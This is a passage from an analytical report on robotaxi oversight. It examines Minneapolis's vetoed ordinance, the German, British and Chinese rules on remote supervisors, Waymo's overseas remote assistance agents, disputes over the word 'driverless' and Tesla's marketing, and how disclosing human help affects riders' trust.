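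On October 1, the council approved an ordinance requiring a person in the car, and Mayor Jacob Frey said the next day that he was vetoing it (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On October 15, the council voted seven to five to override the veto, short of the nine votes it needed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). The requirement is therefore not law, though Wonsley said that she and her allies would try again (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*).

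Frey called the ordinance a back-door ban on companies like Waymo, and a rough cost estimate supports him. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week with about 3,000 cars, or about 19 rides per car per day. If each car were in service 16 hours a day with an employee earning $16 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, the employee would add about $13 to the cost of each ride. A company would then have little reason to pay for both the software and the employee.

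Some of the sponsors might not mind that outcome, since keeping robotaxis out would protect existing drivers completely. The safety argument is weaker. A person in the driver's seat can prevent crashes, but attention fades when the software rarely fails, and the city would have had no easy way to check whether the monitors were watching. California's power to put a person back in the car seems better for safety, because it responds to a specific problem and the requirement ends when the company has fixed it.

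Waymo has tested in Minneapolis since last winter with people behind the wheel, but has not yet carried customers there. The St. Paul council voted the same week to have its planning commission study safety rules, data sharing and worker protections.

### Germany, Britain and China

Germany added the role of "technical supervisor" to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The supervisor is a natural person who can remotely switch off the vehicle's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to assess it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it endangers nobody, and the car must not carry out an instruction that would put people at risk.

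Motional's cars follow a similar sequence in the United States by choice, while German law requires it and gives the supervisor duties of their own. In the school bus case, the Waymo agent answered a question about what was visible, and the software then decided to go. A German supervisor would have had to approve driving past the bus, and that approval is harder to give by accident and easier to trace afterwards.

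Germany also requires much higher qualifications than California. The 2022 ordinance implementing the law required supervisors to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a technician's certificate in a relevant field. It's hard to see why someone would need a degree to judge whether a car can pass a parked van, and the requirement would make a large remote workforce expensive. The vehicle's registered keeper must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties. The keeper must also pay compensation after a crash even if no one proves fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries, twice the limit for ordinary cars.

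Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places its main duties on companies. Each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If no one on board could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey, detect problems and respond to them. One company can fill both roles. An injured person claims from the vehicle's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

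The British definition would disqualify some American services. Under the Act, a vehicle drives itself only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A Tesla would fail if an employee held a finger over the stop button or a following crew was ready to halt it by radio. A Waymo that occasionally sends questions to an agent would probably pass.

The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. Cruise's omission of the dragging from its crash report is the kind of conduct the Act addresses. In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so the licensing system is largely untested.

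China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in late 2023 that allowed fully autonomous taxis to run without staff on board in designated areas if the city government consented and there was at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Taxis with lower levels of automation had to carry a driver or safety operator. Responsibility for crashes depends partly on local law. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a fully driverless car must pay for the damage if the car was at fault, and can then seek the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

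At China's ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February 2026, when it had about 70. That many people could easily have handled the San Francisco power cut, but on a normal day they would have had almost nothing to do unless their job was to watch the cars continuously. That is a different job, and people's attention fades while doing it. A fixed ratio also gives a company no reward for software that needs less help. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer from remote staff would address the blocked streets more directly and let the company choose between hiring people and improving the software.

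### The dispute over overseas staff

At a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Markey that some of the company's remote agents work abroad. About half of its agents are in the Philippines. The six other companies that Markey questioned keep their remote staff in the United States, and Steakley presented Tesla's as a source of "high-quality American jobs". Critics of Waymo's arrangement raise several objections, some stronger than others.

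Many of Waymo's agents have no US driving licence, and this attracts more attention than any other issue. McNamara replied that agents abroad must hold a valid Philippine licence, which Waymo continuously verifies. They must also have a clean driving record, pass drug tests, speak English at an upper-intermediate level and train on local American road rules. California's DMV confirmed to the Assembly that a foreign licence counts as valid, which allows companies to run remote operations from outside the country.

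A driving licence is a weak guide to competence at this job. It shows that someone can handle a car, which the agents never do, and that they once knew the traffic rules of the place that issued it. Those rules matter for some questions, such as when other traffic must stop for a school bus, but the agent who answered that question wrongly for a car in Austin was in Michigan. Testing all agents, including American staff, on the traffic law of each state whose cars they help would address the concern better than a rule about where their licences come from.

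Jurisdiction is a better objection to using remote agents abroad. If a remote agent contributes to a death, American investigators can compel testimony from someone in Michigan, but generally not from a Philippine citizen in the Philippines. The United States and the Philippines have an extradition treaty, but it covers only serious crimes and the process is slow. Waymo also supervises these agents partly through outside vendors, which puts another company between the regulator and the agent.

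Waymo's replies partly address this. It logs every interaction, so investigators would have the video the agent saw and the answer the agent gave, which are usually better evidence than memory. The staff who handle collisions and talk to the police all work in the United States. Regulators can also act against Waymo itself, and its permits give them far more leverage than any agent's cooperation would. But the records may not show the reason for an agent's mistake, such as pressure to answer quickly. California could require companies, as a condition of the permit, to make remote staff available for interviews wherever they work.

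The security objection to foreign sites is that criminals or a hostile government may be able to penetrate them more easily. McNamara said that agents use company devices with hardware-based authentication and cannot bring personal electronics onto the floor. He also pointed to Waymo's support for a US Commerce Department rule on foreign vehicle technology. The rule targets China and Russia, so it has little bearing on contractors in the Philippines.

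The damage an intruder could do depends more on what the remote agents' tools allow than on the country the agents work in. Someone with an agent's account could give the ADS false answers to factual questions, which it has trouble checking. An attacker who gave many cars bad answers at once might also leave them stuck across a city. Neither attack depends on having agents in the Philippines, but using more sites and vendors increases the number of people who could be bribed or deceived. Privacy is also a concern, because agents who check whether a car is empty or clean presumably see inside it.

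The objection about jobs is valid, but the number of jobs is small. If half of the 70 people on duty at any time are abroad, covering their posts around the clock takes about 150 full-time workers. A fleet of 20,000 cars with the same ratio of agents to cars would need about 1,000 workers abroad. McNamara wrote that the number of remote agents "pales in comparison" with the local work Waymo creates for mechanics, electricians and depot staff. He did not compare it with the number of taxi and ride-hailing drivers the cars could replace, which was the loss that worried the sponsors in Minneapolis.

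Overseas staffing may have a safety advantage, though Waymo did not claim this in its letter. Night in California is daytime in the Philippines, so agents there can cover those hours without working at night. Tired people make more mistakes, and a rule that brought all the work back to the United States would put more of it on night shifts. Waymo measures its agents' correctness, so it could check whether this matters in practice by comparing the error rates of U.S. and Philippine agents by hour of the day, and publish the result.

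## The word "driverless" and what riders are told

In California, a company needs a "driverless" permit to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. To get one, it must maintain a two-way link between each car and its remote staff. Most riders probably think "driverless" means that no person is involved in operating the car.

A company that calls its service driverless could mean that no one is in the driver's seat, that no employee is in the car, that no one drives the car remotely, or that no human helps it at all. A service can fit one of these meanings but not another. Tesla's Austin cars had an employee sitting beside the empty driver's seat. Vay's rental cars in Las Vegas travel to customers with nobody on board, but a person in an office steers them.

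| Service | Person in the driver's seat? | Employee in the car? | Remote driving? | Any human help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's public service | No | No | No, by its own account | Yes |
| Zoox's public service | The car has no such seat | No | No, by its own account | Yes |
| Tesla in Austin, with monitors | Only on highways | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Tesla in Austin, without monitors | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
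| Tesla in the San Francisco Bay Area | Yes | Yes | Not needed, since a driver is there | Yes |
| Vay, delivering an empty car | No | No | Always | Yes |

No existing service would have a "No" in the last column, so if "driverless" meant no human help at all, the word would not yet describe any service.

SAE International uses "driverless" more narrowly. In its standard, a car is in "driverless operation" when it is empty or when nobody on board is driving or standing by to take over. The standard defines remote assistance as advice to a car in driverless operation, so receiving advice does not in itself stop a car from being driverless in SAE's sense. The standard discourages "autonomous" and "self-driving", partly because they obscure whether a vehicle depends on anyone outside it.

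"Unsupervised" is mainly Tesla's word. Tesla sells car owners "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the owner supervises, and applies "unsupervised" to robotaxis with no monitor on board. That use is reasonable if nobody else is watching the road for the car. It would have been wrong in January 2026 if the crews following Tesla's empty cars could stop them.

"Robotaxi" is used even more loosely. In 2025 a US trademark examiner refused to register the word for Tesla's vehicles, finding that it merely described them. Tesla uses it in the Bay Area for cars with a human driver.

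### "Fully autonomous" since June 2025

In her letter to Senator Markey of March 26, 2026, Steakley wrote that Tesla had operated a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. Fortune (2025) described the same service in August of that year as having "safety drivers in the passenger seat". The term "drivers" is confusing because these employees had no steering wheel, but they were in the cars. Tesla did not announce rides without them until January 2026.

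Tesla could defend the sentence by citing the automation levels, since a level 4 prototype is still level 4 when an employee watches over it. On that reading, "fully autonomous" describes the software, however many people monitor it.

But Steakley was describing a service, and Tesla has treated the monitors as important elsewhere, announcing their removal as a milestone and giving investors a separate count of the miles driven without them. A senator who read only the letter would not have learned that the service had an employee in every car for its first seven months.

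Waymo uses the phrase more carefully. In *Written Testimony*, its chief safety officer, Peña (2026), told the Senate Commerce Committee that the company had completed nearly 200 million "fully autonomous" miles "entirely without a human behind the wheel". This wording makes clear that the total excludes miles with someone in the driver's seat, though it still includes miles on which the car requested human help.

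Tesla's letter was franker about remote driving than its earlier testimony. At the February 4 hearing, Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, told senators that the controls for going, stopping and steering "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Tangermann's (2026) *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. Seven weeks later, Steakley wrote that remote operators could take direct control. Before Moravy testified, one remote operator had already steered a car into a metal fence and another had hit a construction barricade.

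Moravy was talking about security and may have meant that an intruder could not reach the controls. Steakley wrote that Tesla's automated driving system (ADS) has to grant an operator access, which might technically reconcile the two statements. Still, anyone listening to Moravy would have concluded that nobody outside a Tesla could steer it. The senators could not have learned otherwise from the federal crash data, because Tesla was still redacting its narratives.

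### Does a car that needs help have a driver?

Critics who say the services are misnamed argue, roughly, that robotaxis need remote staff, that these staff do part of the driving, and that a car people partly drive is not driverless.

Robotaxi services need remote staff, but it is less clear that the cars need them to drive. Nalevanko wrote that Zoox's cars can operate, and pull over, without a connection to remote staff. If that is right, the cars need people to finish some trips but not to stop safely. The San Francisco power cut is good evidence that a fleet without remote staff would soon block traffic, but not that its cars would crash.

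Whether "driverless" is accurate depends on whether remote staff do part of the driving. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on their safety for about 30 years, makes the best case that they do in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that watching the road and recognising what is on it are part of the driving task, so a person who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has done some of the driving. In one such case, Waymo attributed a car's running of a red light in 2024 to a wrong prompt from a remote assistant, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*.

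Koopman also objects to Peña's description of an agent's advice as "just one additional input". An accelerator pedal is one input to the computer that sets a modern car's speed, and whoever presses it is driving. An agent could therefore be driving even if the advice is only one input, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the car normally responds to the pedal as instructed and can reject the agent's advice.

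Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, takes the opposite view, that people help drivers all the time without becoming drivers. He compares remote assistance to air traffic control and to a taxi driver radioing dispatch about a confusing situation. A better example for his side might be a worker who waves a reversing lorry into a loading bay. The driver can't see the gap and relies entirely on the worker's eyes, yet nobody would say the worker was driving.

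Miller's comparison fits some requests much better than others. An agent who tells a car that the left lane is open is doing what a dispatcher might do. But when an agent tells it that a light is red, or that a school bus has no active signals, the agent is making up for the car's failure to recognize something any licensed driver can see.

The companies disagree about whether their remote staff are like dispatchers. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) mentioned aircraft dispatchers in its letters of February 3 and cited the federal rules for certifying them. Waymo replied that the analogy was wrong, because a dispatcher monitors a flight throughout, while a Waymo agent answers one request and moves on to another car. But Interiano wrote that Aurora's staff advise its trucks "in the same way traditional dispatch does for human drivers today".

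Waymo's objection is factually sound, and the comparison would also be inconvenient for the company. In the United States, an airline dispatcher needs a federal certificate and shares responsibility with the captain for releasing the flight. Pilots must follow air traffic controllers' instructions except in an emergency. Anyone who defends remote assistance by comparing it to aviation should accept that aviation licenses the people who assist pilots.

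Koopman goes further and suggests that a Waymo car may drop to level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, then return to level 4. The SAE standard allows a car to change levels during a trip, but Waymo's agents do not supervise the car as a level 2 driver must, and the ADS still has to brake while an agent looks at the video. Calling this level 2 would overstate what the agent does and suggest protection that the passengers don't have.

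Whether a partly driven car counts as driverless depends on what the speaker means by the word. If it means that nobody on board is driving, a Waymo qualifies however much remote advice it gets, and so does a Tesla that a remote operator is steering out of an alley. If it means that nobody is driving the car from anywhere, the Tesla doesn't qualify while the operator is steering, but the Waymo does unless giving it information counts as driving.

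Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, avoids the problem by treating the company as the driver. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) told senators that the company acts through its machines and its human agents. This approach is attractive in law because it doesn't matter whether a machine or a person made the mistake. But it also means that every robotaxi has a driver, so it gives companies little help in deciding whether to advertise a service as "driverless."

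The argument therefore applies to any company that implies it needs no human help, and to Tesla whenever an operator has the controls. In Waymo's case, it shows only that an agent sometimes makes a judgement the software could not. Koopman told Hawkins that the important question is whether the arrangement with the remote human is acceptably safe, since every robotaxi will need one for the foreseeable future. That seems right, and what companies call their cars doesn't change whether the arrangement is safe.

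### The Senate hearing

Peña's six-page written testimony for the February 4 hearing never mentioned remote assistance. The closest it came was a reference to the "dispatchers and facilities managers" who help run Waymo's operations. Markey had written to the company about its remote staff the day before the hearing, so the subject cannot have come as a surprise.

The fullest account of the exchange is Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026). Blaze Media is partisan, but its headline got the main point right. Peña said of the agents, "They do not remotely drive the vehicles", and that the car was always in charge of driving. When Markey asked whether a human helps the car through difficult situations, Peña said yes. He confirmed that some of the agents were in the Philippines but did not know how many. Markey called this "completely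 unacceptable".

A good many outlets reported an admission of remote driving that Peña had expressly denied.

- Audacy's *Waymo confirms overseas remote drivers support robotaxis in rare situations* reported that the cars "can hand control to remote human drivers".
- In Tech Newsday's *Autonomous robotaxis still rely on overseas human operators, Waymo admits* (2026), Peña acknowledged that control "can be handed off to remote drivers".
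- TechSpot's headline was the most memorable: Sims (2026), in *Waymo Admits That Its Autopilot Is Often Just Guys from the Philippines*. The site corrected its wording about switching control on February 10, as a copy of the article, *Remote drivers intervene in unusual situations*, shows.
- The Daily Dot had Peña insisting that the operators do not drive the cars remotely "most of the time", a qualification he never made.

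It is easy to see how the mistake happened. Markey asked about "operators", which sounds like people who operate cars. Peña agreed that they help the car to navigate, which in ordinary English sounds close to taking over. The mention of the Philippines made the exchange newsworthy, and the word "admits" in the headline gave readers reason to think that Waymo had been hiding something.

Waymo had already described its remote staff in a blog post in May 2024, and The Autopian complained that videos were presenting well-known facts as a "SHOCKING REVELATION". The Verge's reporter watched the whole hearing and posted a correction under the heading *No, remote operators in the Philippines are not ‘controlling’ Waymo robotaxis* (2026). Markey's phrase "transatlantic backseat drivers", which The Verge quoted in *Senators grill Waymo and Tesla over robotaxi safety, liability, and China*, was also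 wrong, since the Philippines is across the Pacific from the United States.

Waymo still deserves some of the blame. Its safety chief, Peña, testified about 200 million fully autonomous miles without mentioning the people who help, then couldn't say how many of them work abroad, which made bad headlines likely. Miller, who defends remote assistance, thinks the industry's reluctance to talk about it is a real problem. Waymo published the figures 13 days after the hearing. If Peña had brought them, the coverage might have focused on 70 people assisting 3,000 cars.

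Koopman thought the same testimony was evasive. He noted that Peña had denied remote driving in general but had not denied that agents perform some of the driving task, and he invited Waymo to say in writing that its assistants are not drivers. McNamara came close in his February 17 letter, writing that Waymo does not use remote drivers and has never used remote driving "where a human performs the Dynamic Driving Task". SAE International and California both count someone who performs only *part* of that task in real time as a remote driver, so the sentence doesn't fully answer Koopman. More usefully, McNamara also wrote that Waymo's outside auditors had checked whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

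### What riders see

Someone booking a ride in the Waymo app is unlikely to have read the company's 2024 blog post. Waymo invites the public in Houston to "hail a fully autonomous ride". Its help pages give a little more detail, and Koopman quotes a sentence from them that begins, "Waymo doesn't operate any of its cars remotely". This is accurate about remote driving, except perhaps for the 2 mph tool for stopped cars, but a rider could easily take it to mean that no remote staff are involved.

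According to the rest of the sentence, a car in autonomous mode is responsible for its own driving at all times. Koopman objects that a car asking for help is not really in autonomous mode, but under California's definition it is, because the ADS is still performing the driving task. His better objection is that a car can't be legally responsible for anything, and an injured rider needs to know which company is.

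According to Steakley, Tesla riders who ask for help can talk to a remote operator over two-way audio. She did not say whether the car tells passengers when an operator has taken over the steering. It should, because a passenger in a stuck car might reasonably want to get out before someone tries to steer it past a dumpster over a mobile connection. One line on the screen would be enough, and it would reveal no trade secrets.

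Riders may also care who can see them. The companies' letters to Markey differ on this in ways that would be hard to guess from their apps.

| Company | What it told Markey about riders and their data |
|---|---|
| Motional | Remote agents have no access to interior cameras or cabin audio |
| Zoox | Remote staff cannot see riders' personal information |
| May Mobility | It does not keep the raw data streamed to agents after the session ends |
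| Waymo | Some agents check whether the car is occupied or clean |
| Tesla | Operators can talk with riders; stored data stays inaccessible except after a safety-critical event, with consent or where the law requires |

Steakley's statement about Tesla's data refers to the company's privacy notice for robotaxi riders and concerns what the company stores. The letter does not address what an operator can watch live while helping a car, so it doesn't tell riders whether a stranger might be looking at them.

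After a crash, the terms of service can matter more than any of this. Smith describes a 2019 crash that killed one person and seriously injured another while the driver was relying on Tesla's driver-assistance system. He writes that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers and had not agreed to arbitration. A jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. An arbitration clause in a robotaxi's terms would keep its passengers out of court, but a pedestrian hit by the same car could still sue.

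### Tesla's Bay Area service

Customers in San Francisco and Austin order rides through the same Robotaxi app. In Austin the car may arrive empty, while in the Bay Area a Tesla employee sits in the driver's seat, using the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software.

Tesla runs the Bay Area cars on a charter-transport permit, the kind a limousine company holds. When the service opened in July 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission said the permit covered rides in ordinary vehicles with a human driver and did not allow Tesla to carry the public in autonomous ones. The state therefore regards the employee as the driver, assisted by the software, and not just as a safety driver.

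Tesla can fairly say that every passenger notices the person at the wheel, but passengers may still misunderstand that person's job. Someone who believes they have ordered a robotaxi may assume the employee is a temporary legal formality, when in fact the employee has to watch the road all the time. When a passenger filmed a Bay Area driver asleep in November 2025, nobody was doing that job, and a passenger who trusted the name "robotaxi" might not have woken him.

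### California's case over "Autopilot"

The law on marketing automated driving mostly covers cars that people buy. In July 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the cars needed a driver's constant attention. It sought to suspend the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers must stay attentive and argued that the department had known about the names for years without objecting.

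An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla. She found "Full Self-Driving Capability" simply false, and "Autopilot" ambiguous in a way that misled buyers but let the company deny doing so. She proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days. In December the department adopted her findings, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its wording before the sales suspension took effect.

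Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licence. Tesla sued that month to have the finding overturned.

Tesla lost the argument and kept selling cars. That outcome took more than three years, during which Tesla sold many cars under both names. Still, a regulator established that a name can mislead even if the manual is accurate, which is what matters for robotaxis.

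A separate California law, in force since 2023, bars manufacturers and dealers from naming a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. The law probably doesn't cover the Bay Area service, because "Robotaxi" is the name of a ride and the feature in the car has "Supervised" in its name. It also wouldn't apply to a claim like Waymo's. California law treats a level 4 car as an autonomous vehicle whether or not remote agents advise it, so a company can call the car fully autonomous without mentioning the agents.

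Ordinary consumer law could fill the gap, because it forbids claims that mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. In 2021, Senators Edward J. Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how Tesla advertised its driver assistance. A 2026 report from Markey's office argued that, given this history, Tesla should expect doubts about whether its robotaxis rely on people without disclosing it.

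Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets ministers reserve certain words for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to use those words to market anything else. In 2025 China told its carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" driving. Restrictions on reserved words are easy to enforce, but they would not stop a company that is entitled to use a word from letting people infer too much from it.

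### Autonowashing

In 2020 Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with automated vehicles, coined the term "autonowashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for unverified or misleading claims about how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. Dixon was concerned that drivers who believe such claims stop paying attention.

Steakley's "fully autonomous" fits the definition closely if the Austin monitors were there to supervise. The Bay Area's "Robotaxi" is another close fit. Waymo's silence about its agents fits less well because the definition concerns supervision, which the agents don't do, and a passenger who has never heard of them is in no danger from falling asleep.

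The idea has weaknesses even where it fits best. It assumes that people agree on how much supervision a system needs, but for a robotaxi in testing they often disagree about this. It also assumes that wording has a large effect on behavior, but Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, knew that Uber's software needed watching and still looked away.

It also covers errors in only one direction. Someone who read in February 2026 that Waymo's "autopilot" was often just people in the Philippines came away about as wrong as a Tesla owner who thinks the car can drive itself. They might also have been put off a service that, by Waymo's figures, has about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers.

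### Whether admitting to human help costs trust

Companies may be quiet about remote staff because they expect disclosure to put riders off. In a 2025 poll by the motoring organisation AAA, 13% of US drivers trusted self-driving vehicles, 61% were afraid of them and 26% were unsure, according to WCBM's *Self-driving car industry ‘trying to overcome human error’*. The poll was about self-driving vehicles in general, so it doesn't measure what people would think if they knew someone was available to help.

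Research suggests that a system's name affects what drivers think it can do. For a paper published in 2020, Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 American drivers, giving them the names of five level 2 systems and no other description. When asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety introduced 90 drivers to the same system under one of two names, each with a matching briefing. Drivers given the more ambitious name and more optimistic briefing were more likely to overestimate the system.

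A gap of 15 percentage points from a name alone is large, but some of it probably reflects what people had heard about Tesla, because "Autopilot" was already famous.

Dong, DiScenna and Guerra asked regular public transport users in the Philadelphia area whether they would ride a driverless bus. About two-thirds said they would if an employee was on board to monitor the bus or help passengers, but only 13% would without one. If people feel the same way about cars, companies have a reason to advertise human backup.

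Riders may not feel the same way about a remote agent as about an employee on the bus. The employee is visible and can also deal with a drunk or a medical emergency, and the survey asked what people would do, years before most of them had seen a driverless vehicle. A remote agent is invisible, perhaps abroad, and comes to mind mainly when the car is stuck. The anger in February 2026 was largely about where the agents were and the suspicion that they had been kept secret. Miller heard from three people after the hearing, and all of them thought Waymo had been caught out, as one would expect of people who learned about the agents from a senator instead of from the company.

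More trust is not always better. A passenger in an empty Waymo has nothing to supervise, so too much trust does them little harm. In a Bay Area car with a driver, a passenger who trusts the software too much might not speak up when the driver nods off. Disclosure should aim to match passengers' trust to the particular car they are in.

Waymo could test how disclosure affects riders' trust at almost no cost. It could show half the riders in a trial a sentence in the app explaining that remote staff sometimes advise the car but cannot steer it, then ask all of them whether they trusted the car completely. If about 50% would say yes without seeing the sentence, detecting a change of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 riders in each group. At 400,000 rides a week, Waymo carries enough people for both groups in about an hour and a half.
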